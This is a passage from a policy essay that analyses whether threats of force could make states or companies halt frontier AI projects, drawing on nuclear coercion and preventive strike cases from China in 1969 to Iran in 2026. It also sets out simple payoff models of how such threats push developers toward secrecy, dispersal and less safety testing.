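Sechser has argued elsewhere that a target facing a stronger challenger has more reason to protect its reputation by standing firm. Pauly similarly suggests that a stronger state makes more credible threats but has less to stop it from hurting the target afterwards. Selection may also explain part of the pattern. A weak state that knows it would lose may give way before its powerful neighbour makes any explicit threat, so these successes never enter the data. Sechser compares only two variables at a time and warns that his figures can't replace a fuller statistical analysis.

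Credibility also matters. Threats accompanied by a show of force, such as mobilising troops, succeeded 50 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for those without one. States that mobilise may care more about the dispute, which could explain some of the difference.

Other counts give similar or lower figures. Pauly cites studies in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find a 30 percent success rate for nuclear compellence. They think a large nuclear advantage can help in some crises. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on more than 200 compellent threats, finds that nuclear states do no better than other states.

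None of these figures proves that deterrence is easier. Successful deterrence often leaves no trace, so nobody can calculate a comparable success rate.

### Why targets expect punishment anyway

A threatening party seems to have little reason to attack once the target has complied. Many scholars therefore assume that r, the probability of an attack despite compliance, is close to zero. Pauly's main contribution is to explain why targets don't assume this.

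Some threateners are insincere. They may want a war and use the demand as cover, or want to make an example of the target. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship Mayaguez, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, because he wanted to discourage others.

Sincere threateners also find it hard to reassure their targets, because they often make several demands and tie them all to the same punishment. In the 1970s and 1980s South Africa's leaders expected economic sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about their nuclear weapons, so they had little to gain by giving them up. China might reason similarly if it expected Washington to restrict its chip supply whether or not China paused an AI project.

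Others besides the threatener may also be able to attack, so a target that satisfies one government can still be harmed by that government's ally, legislature or successor. Finally, complying can reveal information that leads the threatener to demand more or decide to strike. For example, a developer that opens its laboratory to inspectors may show them a model far more capable than they had suspected.

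Pauly recommends that threateners attach a separate punishment to each demand, control potential spoilers, and show the target what they already know. For example, a government that wanted a developer to admit to a secret training run could first prove that it had found the run. The developer would then know that confessing would reveal little.

Governments don't seem to put much effort into assuring targets that they will be safe if they comply. Pauly counted threats and assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that a coercer's power and reputation for restraint determine whether a target believes such assurances.

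### China in 1969

The Soviet Union used nuclear threats in 1969 to bring China to talks about their border. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) dates the start of the crisis to 2 March, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on a disputed river island. On 29 March Moscow proposed talks, and it did so several more times afterwards. Meanwhile, it told listeners in Mandarin radio broadcasts that China would be helpless against Soviet nuclear rockets.

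China did not believe the threats at first. Its premier, Zhou Enlai, called Soviet behaviour "an empty show of strength". In May China agreed to talk only if Moscow first admitted that the existing border treaties were unequal, a condition China must have known Moscow would refuse.

By the end of August the Chinese had changed their minds. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush. Five days later a Soviet diplomat in Washington, whom the National Security Archive identifies as a KGB officer, asked a US official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments about such an attack. Gerson thinks this report did the most to convince Beijing that the threat was real, because a government seems unlikely to raise such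 a plan with foreigners unless it is serious. When Moscow proposed talks again a few weeks later, China agreed.

The Soviets had done little to reassure the Chinese. China's leaders came to suspect that the talks were a cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October they had fled Beijing, and on 18 October they put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so.

China probably complied despite this fear because it gave up so little by talking. If B is 2 rather than 10 in the earlier example, the target complies even when r is 0.35. Moscow did not ask China to give up its nuclear weapons or any territory as a condition of the talks, which went on for more than a decade before producing a conclusive settlement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

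A government might therefore be able to frighten a rival into talks about AI. The case provides much less evidence about whether it could frighten the rival into abandoning a project. The Chinese alert also shows how dangerous the attempt could be, even if it worked.

### North Korea in 1994

North Korea gave up more in 1994 and received more in return. The United States wanted it to freeze its plutonium programme and accept inspections. The Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* recounts a speech that May in which the defence secretary, William Perry, said that the United States and South Korea must take North Korea's forces and harsh rhetoric seriously and plan accordingly.

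That October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. According to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, North Korea was to receive two nuclear power reactors of a different type by 2003, up to 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready, and a formal American assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

Under its Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea stopped its working reactor at Yongbyon and halted construction of two larger ones. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* quotes an estimate by Thomas Hubbard, a former ambassador to South Korea, that North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. But the reactors it was promised in return were never finished. North Korea later decided to restart Yongbyon and leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,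 according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program* (2005).

It is hard to tell how much the threat contributed, because large rewards came with it. In the compliance condition, a reward offsets part of B. In the example, a reward worth 5 would halve B, and the target would then tolerate an r of up to 0.3 instead of 0.2.

The freeze also left North Korea's reactors standing, so the country could restart them if Washington broke its word. That made compliance less risky but easier to reverse. The same would be true of a paused AI project, because a developer that keeps its chips and weights can resume work quickly. A threatener could also demand that the developer delete the weights. The halt would then last longer, but the developer would be more likely to refuse, because it could not quickly resume work if the threatener broke its word.

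### Libya in 2003

Libya is the hardest of the three tests, since Muammar Qaddafi agreed to abandon his entire nuclear weapons programme. Many American officials attributed his decision to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which showed what could happen to a dictator whom the United States suspected of having such weapons. Pauly argues that fear alone had repeatedly failed to persuade him.

American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986 and hit one of Qaddafi's homes. He continued his nuclear programme, partly because he thought Washington wanted to overthrow him whatever he did. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 he took American threats very seriously, yet Libya paid between $100 million and $200 million for a complete uranium enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

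In the meantime the United States and Britain had separated their demands. In 1998 they offered to end United Nations sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, while American sanctions stayed in place because of Libya's weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999. Washington could then drop its goal of removing Qaddafi, though it still had to convince him that it had.

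Secret talks on the weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi worried that they were a trap. The Americans and British kept out anyone who might derail them, including Israel and John Bolton, a hawkish State Department official. In October the Americans and British seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya and told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. Qaddafi's son later said that this discretion had reassured his father. Libya let inspectors in within two weeks. In November the negotiators produced a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of Libya's programme, after which the Libyans admitted much more.

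American troops captured Saddam Hussein in mid-December, days before Libya was due to announce its decision. Although this made the threat to Qaddafi more credible, he hesitated and asked for assurances that he would not be next, which suggests that credibility was not all that mattered. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned him and promised a positive response. Libya made its announcement on 19 December.

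Pauly's account fits the compliance condition well, but it can't settle how much the assurances mattered. Libya also badly wanted relief from sanctions, and it gave in during a year when the threat was unusually believable. Pauly admits that there is less direct evidence of how the Libyans interpreted some of the signals. Other scholars think Libya's programme was so far from producing a bomb that Qaddafi gave up little. If so, B was low, and Libya's case resembles China's in 1969 more than it first appears to.

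The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya and restored full diplomatic relations. Britain went further in 2006, when it and Libya signed a letter promising not to use force against each other. But in 2011, when Qaddafi threatened to crush an uprising, American and British aircraft helped to topple him.

According to Pauly, the 2003 bargain played almost no part in the White House debate about intervening. Barack Obama recalled a few younger staff members worrying that the intervention might persuade countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. No one seems to have set out to betray Qaddafi, but a new president was facing a different crisis, and the old promise no longer seemed important. Any government considering giving up an AI project in return for a promise of safety will probably remember this case.

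### When the company gives in but the government does not

All three cases involved a state that owned its weapons programme. Most leading AI projects belong to companies, which depend on people who can leave.

A threat can hurt a company even if nobody carries it out. An insurer may raise its premium or cancel the policy, engineers may refuse to work at the site, customers may switch to a service that looks safer, and investors may put their money elsewhere. Let K be the company's losses from these reactions, and suppose that halting the project would end them. The company then complies if (p − r)h + K > B. Suppose p is only 0.1, r is 0.05 and h is 50, so the first term is just 2.5. If K is 8, the total is 10.5, and a company with a B of 10 complies.

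A government may value an AI project more than the company building it does, because the government fears falling behind a rival. It would then refuse to comply with a threat that the company would give in to. It could change the company's mind by insuring the site itself, paying for air defences, guaranteeing the company's contracts or ordering it to continue. A threat that works on a company may therefore work only until its government takes notice.

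The departures also depend on r. An insurer cares about the chance of losing the building, whatever the reason for the attack. If halting the project would not make the building much safer, the insurer will still want to leave, so the company has little reason to halt and a good reason to move.

Governments can also resist a threat without deciding to. David Abecassis of MIRI suggests that a state may let private firms keep pursuing superintelligence because it fears that interfering would ruin its chance of winning. To comply with a foreign threat, that state would have to publicly stop its own companies, which would be more humiliating than cancelling a secret government programme.

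Threateners may not distinguish a company from its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A threatener with this view might see one firm's refusal to comply as defiance by its country.

### Threats that enforce an agreement

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME proposed using the threat of airstrikes on data centres to enforce an international moratorium on frontier AI. As MIRI summarises the proposal, the signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement. This assumes that they can detect dangerous work early enough for an airstrike to prevent AI smarter than humans.

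Barnett and Scher describe the peaceful part of this idea in more detail. They call the means of stopping dangerous AI work worldwide an "Off Switch". Governments could use it to impose a halt until researchers were justifiably confident they could proceed safely, which might take decades. MIRI researchers later drafted an international agreement along these lines. Under this agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance partly by tracking chips.

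An agreement could make a state more willing to comply in several ways, one of which is by requiring its rival to stop too. If the state fears the rival more than it wants the technology, this removes much of B. Suppose fear of falling behind accounts for 6 of the 10 in the example. If everyone keeps the agreement, B falls to 4, and the target complies as long as r is below 0.32.

Agreed rules also help with assurance. They define what counts as compliance, so an enforcer can't easily invent new demands, and inspectors can confirm that a state has stopped. Halting a project is also less humiliating under agreed rules, because the government is keeping its word and can point to others doing the same.

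However, a coalition has more members who might attack on their own, which is Pauly's problem of spoilers. Its members may also disagree about whether a violation is serious enough to risk war. Such disagreement lowers p, particularly if the violator has nuclear weapons.

Unlike a signatory that cheats, a country that never signed has accepted no limits and broken no promise. From its point of view, a group of foreign governments is threatening to bomb it unless it obeys rules they wrote, so the threat is about as humiliating as a unilateral one. The coalition would probably have to offer it a share of the benefits of AI or a credible promise not to attack. Barnett and Scher list both as possible ways for governments to move from mutual threats of sabotage to a verified agreement.

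They rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt. The low rating seems reasonable if the major powers comply, but much less so if China or the United States leaves the agreement after ten years and the remaining members have to decide whether to bomb its data centres.

### Promising restraint instead

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a strategy without the threat, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI elsewhere, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and make society more resilient.

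Nobody has to stop anything under this plan, so the compliance condition hardly applies. It depends instead on Mazarr's view of how AI will develop. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains power over all the others. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered disease, an attack on infrastructure or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Threatening to bomb a rival's data centres would do little to prevent most of these.

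He accepts that this could change if a single, decisive threshold appeared. A nervous rival could also mistake his advice to keep investing for racing.

*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why a promise not to misuse an AI lead is hard to believe. One reason is the shift in power, which also undermines promises in Powell's model. A leader who breaks a public promise may lose votes and allies, but these losses could seem trivial compared with the gains from dominating the world. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

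The other difficulty is that one president may sincerely make a promise that the next one does not honor. Qaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons program in a deal with the Bush administration, and the United States helped overthrow him under Obama. Holding great power might also change people's intentions.

The paper therefore distinguishes promises that would be damaging to break from what it calls foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it hard or impossible for the United States to threaten its adversaries' survival. Such guarantees would be more convincing because they don't depend on anyone's future intentions, but some would need technology that does not yet exist. An imperfect promise could still be useful. If a rival expects to catch up, the promise only has to last until then.

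The same two difficulties affect the promise to spare a developer that complies. A state that halts its AI project may grow weaker every year relative to the state that threatened it, leaving the threatener with less to lose by breaking its promise. An agreement that requires both sides to halt reduces this problem, because neither gains on the other as long as both comply.

Like resilience, restraint offers nothing to a government that mainly fears that a project's owner will lose control of it.

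## How threats change developers' secrecy, location and protection

A threatened developer can also carry on in secret. In the example used for the compliance condition, the project is worth 10 and an attack would do 50 worth of harm. An attack is 40 percent likely if the developer refuses and 5 percent likely if it complies. Open defiance is therefore worth 10 − 20 = −10 and complying is worth −2.5, so the developer would comply if it could not hide. But if hiding reduces the project's value by 3 and cuts the chance of an attack to 10 percent, it is worth 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, and the developer continues the project in secret.

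Without a threat, the developer would work openly, because hiding would lower its payoff by 3 and bring no benefit. If a hidden project always faces a quarter of the risk of a visible one, the developer works openly while the chance of an attack on a visible project is below 8 percent, hides between 8 and 76 percent, and stops above that. If it could not hide, it would stop at 25 percent. Over most of the range, a stronger threat therefore changes only how carefully the developer hides.

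The threatener can make hiding less attractive. In the original example, the developer does better by complying if a hidden project runs more than a 19 percent risk of attack, or if hiding lowers the developer's payoff by more than 7.5. Punishing a hidden project twice as hard as an open one would also be just about enough, because it would reduce the value of hiding to −3. Poor assurances make hiding more attractive. If the developer expects a 25 percent chance of attack even after complying, it would rather hide as long as the risk of attack on a hidden project is no more than 39 percent.

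### Iraq after Osirak

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual example of a preventive attack that worked. Eight aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor in under two minutes. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years.

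In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the raid did little to delay Iraq's nuclear program. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. French technicians were always at the site, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited regularly, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection.

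The raid also seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined. He brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller increase, a tenfold rise in the scientists and money committed at the main site. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere.

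Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about what Israel's raid on Osirak interrupted. Reiter reports that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, whereas Braut-Hegghammer thinks Osirak was meant to give Iraq know-how that it could use later in a better reactor. On her account, the raid did more to create the danger, because Iraq had not yet begun the weapons programme that Israel wanted to stop.

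The best case for the raid, which Reiter takes from Jeremy Tamsett, is that it worked by forcing Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Iraq had no bomb by 1991, but by August 1990 it had a working centrifuge and plans for a thousand, and Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter adds that Iraq had not solved several weapon design problems by 1991, so it would probably have had no bomb by then even without the raid.

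Nobody can be sure what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed Osirak. Effective inspections might have pushed Saddam into a secret programme anyway. Reiter argues that the raid probably brought that programme forward. I think the evidence suggests that Israel removed a route to the bomb that Iraq would have struggled to use, and left Iraq with a slower, unmonitored one.

The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) quotes a US State Department assessment from August 1981, which judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have heightened its interest in nuclear weapons.

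Iraq had reasons to hide its nuclear work well before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Israeli agents had damaged the reactor cores in France in 1979, and Iranian aircraft had hit Osirak in 1980. Iraq kept to the visible project anyway, presumably because it needed France, which sent its own technicians along with the reactor. After the 1981 raid, France declined to rebuild Osirak, so Iraq no longer risked losing its supplier by hiding its work.

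### Syria's single site

Syria hid its reactor at al-Kibar from the start. Israel bombed it in September 2007, while Syria was still building it with North Korean help. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Syria then bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. No public evidence suggests that Syria ever rebuilt the reactor.

Syria had put its whole project in one place, so a single raid was enough to destroy it once Israel found the site. A second site would have given Syria a backup, but it would also have needed more builders, suppliers and guards, any of whom could have exposed the project. An AI developer that wants both secrecy and resilience faces the same problem. If each of ten sites independently has a 5 percent chance of exposure, the chance that outsiders discover at least one is about 40 percent.

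In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is, which may explain why Syria gave up and Iraq did not. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that is close to mastering the technology may either give up or speed up. One that has already mastered it can rebuild quickly, has influential people with a stake in rebuilding, and may speed up. Syria, which depended on North Korea, fits the first description. Iran fits the last, and she warned in 2011 that an attack might push it towards a bomb that its leaders had not yet agreed to build.

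The leading AI developers would also fall at the advanced end, since they could start again as soon as they had chips.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency admits it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

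The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating, but it was much less effective against the uranium they had enriched. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) cites diplomats who believe that Iran had stored much of its most highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex that seems to have escaped destruction. The IAEA's estimate of the stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing started. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much there is now, in what form, or where. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, some centrifuges probably survived too, possibly at a plant that inspectors have never seen.

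Attempts to restore access have failed so far. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November (IAEA, 2026). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

By 19 November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the Iranian sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and pointed out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to a visit. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military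 threats* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses cause and effect.

The attacks stopped the inspections, and Iran has chosen not to let them resume. It has reason to fear that a survey of what survived would help someone plan the next attack. Iraq reacted similarly in 1980, when it kept inspectors out of Osirak for a few months after the Iranian raid, saying the building was unsafe. But French technicians stayed on site, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Iran's bombed plants have no equivalent of those technicians.

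Iran's case doesn't clearly show whether attacks cause concealment, because Iran was already secretive before it was attacked. It had built an enrichment plant near Qom in secret and revealed it only in 2009, and it had been cutting back inspectors' access since 2021. Its secrecy since the attacks also doesn't prove that it is rebuilding, since a government with little left might want to hide that too. But the attackers knew much more about Iran's uranium on the morning of 13 June 2025 than they have known since.

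### What makes states attack, and when attacks work

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for the causes of such attacks statistically. They collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested which conditions made this more likely. Three stood out:

- earlier violent conflict between the two states
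- a highly autocratic government in the state with the nuclear programme
- very different foreign policy interests.

FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that other researchers reproduced the result for violent conflict using the original data and code. They got the same coefficient, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If conflict made no difference, an effect at least this large relative to its standard error would arise by chance about once in 200 times. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8, as expected when attacks are so rare.

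Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back, which is bad news for targets that rely on threats of punishment. But a statistical average can miss a few cases in which such fears were decisive. Fuhrmann's survey describes how India called off a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials feared condemnation, and how the United States decided that the consequences of attacking China's or North Korea's facilities would be too severe. Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied only targets without nuclear weapons, so their findings provide little evidence about how China and the United States would treat each other's data centres.

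In a companion study, the two scholars examined the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because they missed or because the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. The attacks that caused delay came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

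Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, argued that Israel could cripple the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes because each depended on a single site whose location Israel knew. Attacks could also scare off foreign suppliers, as happened with France in Iraq's case. They thought that none of this applied to Iran, which had many sites, possibly some secret ones, and enough experts to rebuild without outside help.

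They also thought an attack on Iran fairly unlikely, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with it. That prediction failed, but the reasoning behind it may still hold. Israel and Iran had exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, so by June 2025 the two countries had the history of violent conflict that the statistics linked to attacks.

A government that expects an attack can spread its project out, hide parts of it, and learn to make what it used to import. But moving a project can expose it more than leaving it where it is. In 1944, after repeated attacks on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Germany loaded heavy water and equipment onto a ferry to move them out of the country, and saboteurs sank the ferry.

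### How visible an AI project is

A large data centre is much harder to hide than a hall of centrifuges. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, so the 5-gigawatt site planned near Abu Dhabi would give off about 70 times as much heat as the 70-megawatt Osirak reactor would have at full power. The site would use about as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. Outsiders can also follow the construction, the power lines and often the company's announcements to investors.

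The work inside a data centre is much harder to observe than the building, because the same chips can do many kinds of work. Outsiders knew what the Osirak reactor was doing because French technicians and IAEA inspectors went inside. No foreign government has comparable access to an American or Chinese AI developer. A threatened developer would therefore probably leave its data centres in plain view and become more secretive about its work.

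An attack on a data centre may have the same result as the attack on Iran's enrichment plants, destroying the capacity to make more while leaving the most dangerous existing product unaccounted for. Iran's missing uranium weighs less than half a ton. Its closest counterpart in AI is a file of model weights, which is also compact and can outlast the huge plant that produced it. The attacker's problem is, if anything, harder with weights because, unlike uranium, they can be copied.

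Developers can hide files more easily than people. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Well-known AI researchers who suddenly stopped publishing or left for an unnamed employer could alert a rival in the same way.

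### Needing less compute

Developers keep reducing the computing power needed to train equally good models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years, so work that once needed a 400-megawatt site would need only a 50-megawatt one, roughly the size of the building in Vernon, California. Progress in 2026 may well have been faster, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

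Falling compute requirements make it easier to hide a project that reaches today's frontier, but the frontier also advances. A secret project with an eighth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about two years behind if the compute needed halved every eight months, as it did at the old rate, or one year behind if it halved every four months. A government that only wants a useful system may accept that delay, but one that wants to win a race would be giving up the lead it was seeking.

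Smaller projects may affect what the threatener knows more than they affect the race. If a red line refers to the size of a training run, the threatener has to keep lowering it to catch the same capability, because the computing power needed to reach that capability falls quickly. Each reduction brings more ordinary work under suspicion. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in this respect because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in the same way.

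### Spreading training over several sites

Chips must communicate constantly during training, so developers like to put them together, but the chips don't all have to be in one building. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind also published a method, tested on small models, that let eight groups of chips communicate 500 times less than usual and do about as well. Large developers can therefore use several sites if they accept some extra cost and complexity.

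Whether developers should spread a training run over several sites depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a run takes six months at one site, and spreading it over ten cuts its speed by a fifth, so that it takes seven and a half months. If an attack on the single site would cause a two-year delay, while losing one of the ten sites would cause a delay of only a couple of weeks, spreading out saves time on average once the chance of an attack is above about 6 percent. A company in Iowa and one on the Gulf coast could reasonably choose differently if their chances of being attacked differ.

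Dispersal mainly protects a project and does little to conceal it, because each site needs its own power connection and staff. The United Arab Emirates, which is breaking up its planned campus after Iranian attacks, has not hidden the change and would gain little by doing so. Even without secrecy, dispersal would prevent any single raid from destroying most of the country's computing capacity.

### Building underground or abroad

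Iran's experience shows why governments favour tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names a mountain complex as a possible place for Iran to rebuild its centrifuge programme, since the bombing destroyed so much above ground. An AI developer would gain less from building inside a mountain, because power and cooling equipment is hard to bury. An attacker that can't reach the chips may be able to stop them by cutting off their power or cooling. Tunnels suit spare copies of the weights, and perhaps small installations, better than the main training site.

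Building abroad spreads the risk across more countries and can be quicker where land and power are cheap, but it also exposes a data centre to the host country's enemies. If Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings carry over to AI, the attacker's history with the host would matter as well as its history with the developer's home country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that adversaries who want to harm their rivals may take more interest in data centres as AI infrastructure grows. The host may also want a say in what the developer trains, and its officials may be tempted to access the model weights.

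A developer might keep its most sensitive work at home and use foreign sites to serve customers. That would limit the damage from theft or attack abroad, but the training runs a rival most wants to stop would again be in fewer places.

### Keeping models for internal use

A company reveals a good deal about a model by selling it, because rivals can buy access and test it. If the model stays inside the company, outsiders rely on leaks, spies and what the company publishes. A red line based on capability gives a developer a new reason not to release its best model, since a release would prove that it had crossed the line.

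By not selling the model, the company loses revenue and the chance to learn about faults that customers would have found. It can still use the model for research, which may be worth more than the sales if it speeds up the next model. This case should worry a rival most, because the developer would seem to have stalled while its research was getting faster, and the rival would see nothing until the results arrived.

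The measures differ in cost and in whether they reduce visibility. The table gives rough judgements, which would vary a lot between projects.

| Measure | Speed and money | Talent | Safety oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites | Slower training, duplicated equipment | Needs skilled staff at each site | Little change if one team stays in charge |
| Hardened or underground sites | High building costs, years of work | Remote sites may put people off | Little change |
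| Sites abroad | Can be cheap and quick to build, with added security costs | Larger pool of local staff, harder to vet | Two governments may each leave it to the other |
| Models kept internal | Lost sales, possibly faster research | Staff can't show their work | Fewer outsiders can test the model |
| Whole project secret | Very slow to expand, no outside investors | Few will join, and foreigners may be barred | Very weak unless the state creates its own inspectors |

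### Secrecy that has nothing to do with threats

AI companies were secretive long before anyone threatened their facilities. They hide their training methods from competitors, their data from people who might sue, and unfinished products from everyone. They may also hold back a model because it is too expensive to run or because they think it is unsafe. A rival government that treats this secrecy as evidence of a secret weapons project will suspect companies that have no such project.

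A company with ordinary commercial motives usually conceals how it built a model but advertises what the model can do, because investors and customers need to know. A developer that feared attack would have more reason to conceal how capable its models are and how quickly they are improving. The leading American developers showed little sign of doing this in late 2026. OpenAI published the loss curve of its models in November, and Anthropic responded with its own in December. A company that expected a foreign air force to act on this information would probably not have published it.

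Timing can help show whether a developer changed its behavior because of a threat or for commercial reasons. The United Arab Emirates changed its plans after attacks, so the cause is fairly clear. If a company began disclosing less about its models shortly after a government announced a red line, the threat would be a plausible explanation, but so would a new competitor or a lawsuit. The company might give a commercial reason in either case. Nobody has yet studied enough of these changes to estimate how much threats have increased secrecy.

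The remedy for secrecy depends on the motive. If a company keeps secrets for commercial reasons, a regulator can require confidential disclosure, as regulators do in banking and medicine, and the company loses little if competitors learn nothing. Confidentiality won't reassure a company that fears an attack, because the government that receives the information might be the one making the threat, or might leak it to the one that is.

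### What secrecy does to safety

Outside testers find problems that a developer's own staff miss. If, for example, the staff catch 80 percent of the dangerous flaws in a model and outsiders catch half of the rest, 10 percent get through. Without the outsiders, 20 percent do. AISI could test OpenAI's models with their safeguards switched off only because OpenAI cooperated. A developer that kept its project's existence secret would find it hard to arrange such tests.

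Fear of discovery also discourages careful work, because a secret project is more likely to be exposed the longer it runs. If the chance of exposure is 3 percent each month, a project that takes a year has a 31 percent chance of being exposed before it finishes. Six more months of safety testing would raise that to 42 percent, and would also increase the risk of attack. A threat meant to prevent uncontrolled AI could therefore lead developers to test their AI less.

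Capability red lines could make this worse. A developer might avoid testing whether its model can carry out AI research by itself, because an incriminating result could leak. Its own staff would then miss a warning of danger. Worried employees could not easily go to the press or a regulator, since they would be revealing a target.

Secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous methods, and a government running a single closed project could impose strict rules without worrying about competitors at home. Barnett and Scher count central control of safeguards among the benefits of a national project and rate its risk of misuse as low. But they rate its risk of losing control of the AI as high, compared with medium in a world where threats of sabotage keep development slow. The medium rating depends on the threats slowing development. If developers respond by hiding, their work could become as secret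 as a national project without slowing down.

Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit and keep researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that the United States make immigration easier for AI scientists, but a secret project would probably have to exclude many of them. Saddam could release a physicist from prison and put him in charge, but an American company whose researchers dislike working in secret will lose some of them to its competitors. Those who object on safety grounds may leave first.

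### Guarding the weights and reassuring rivals

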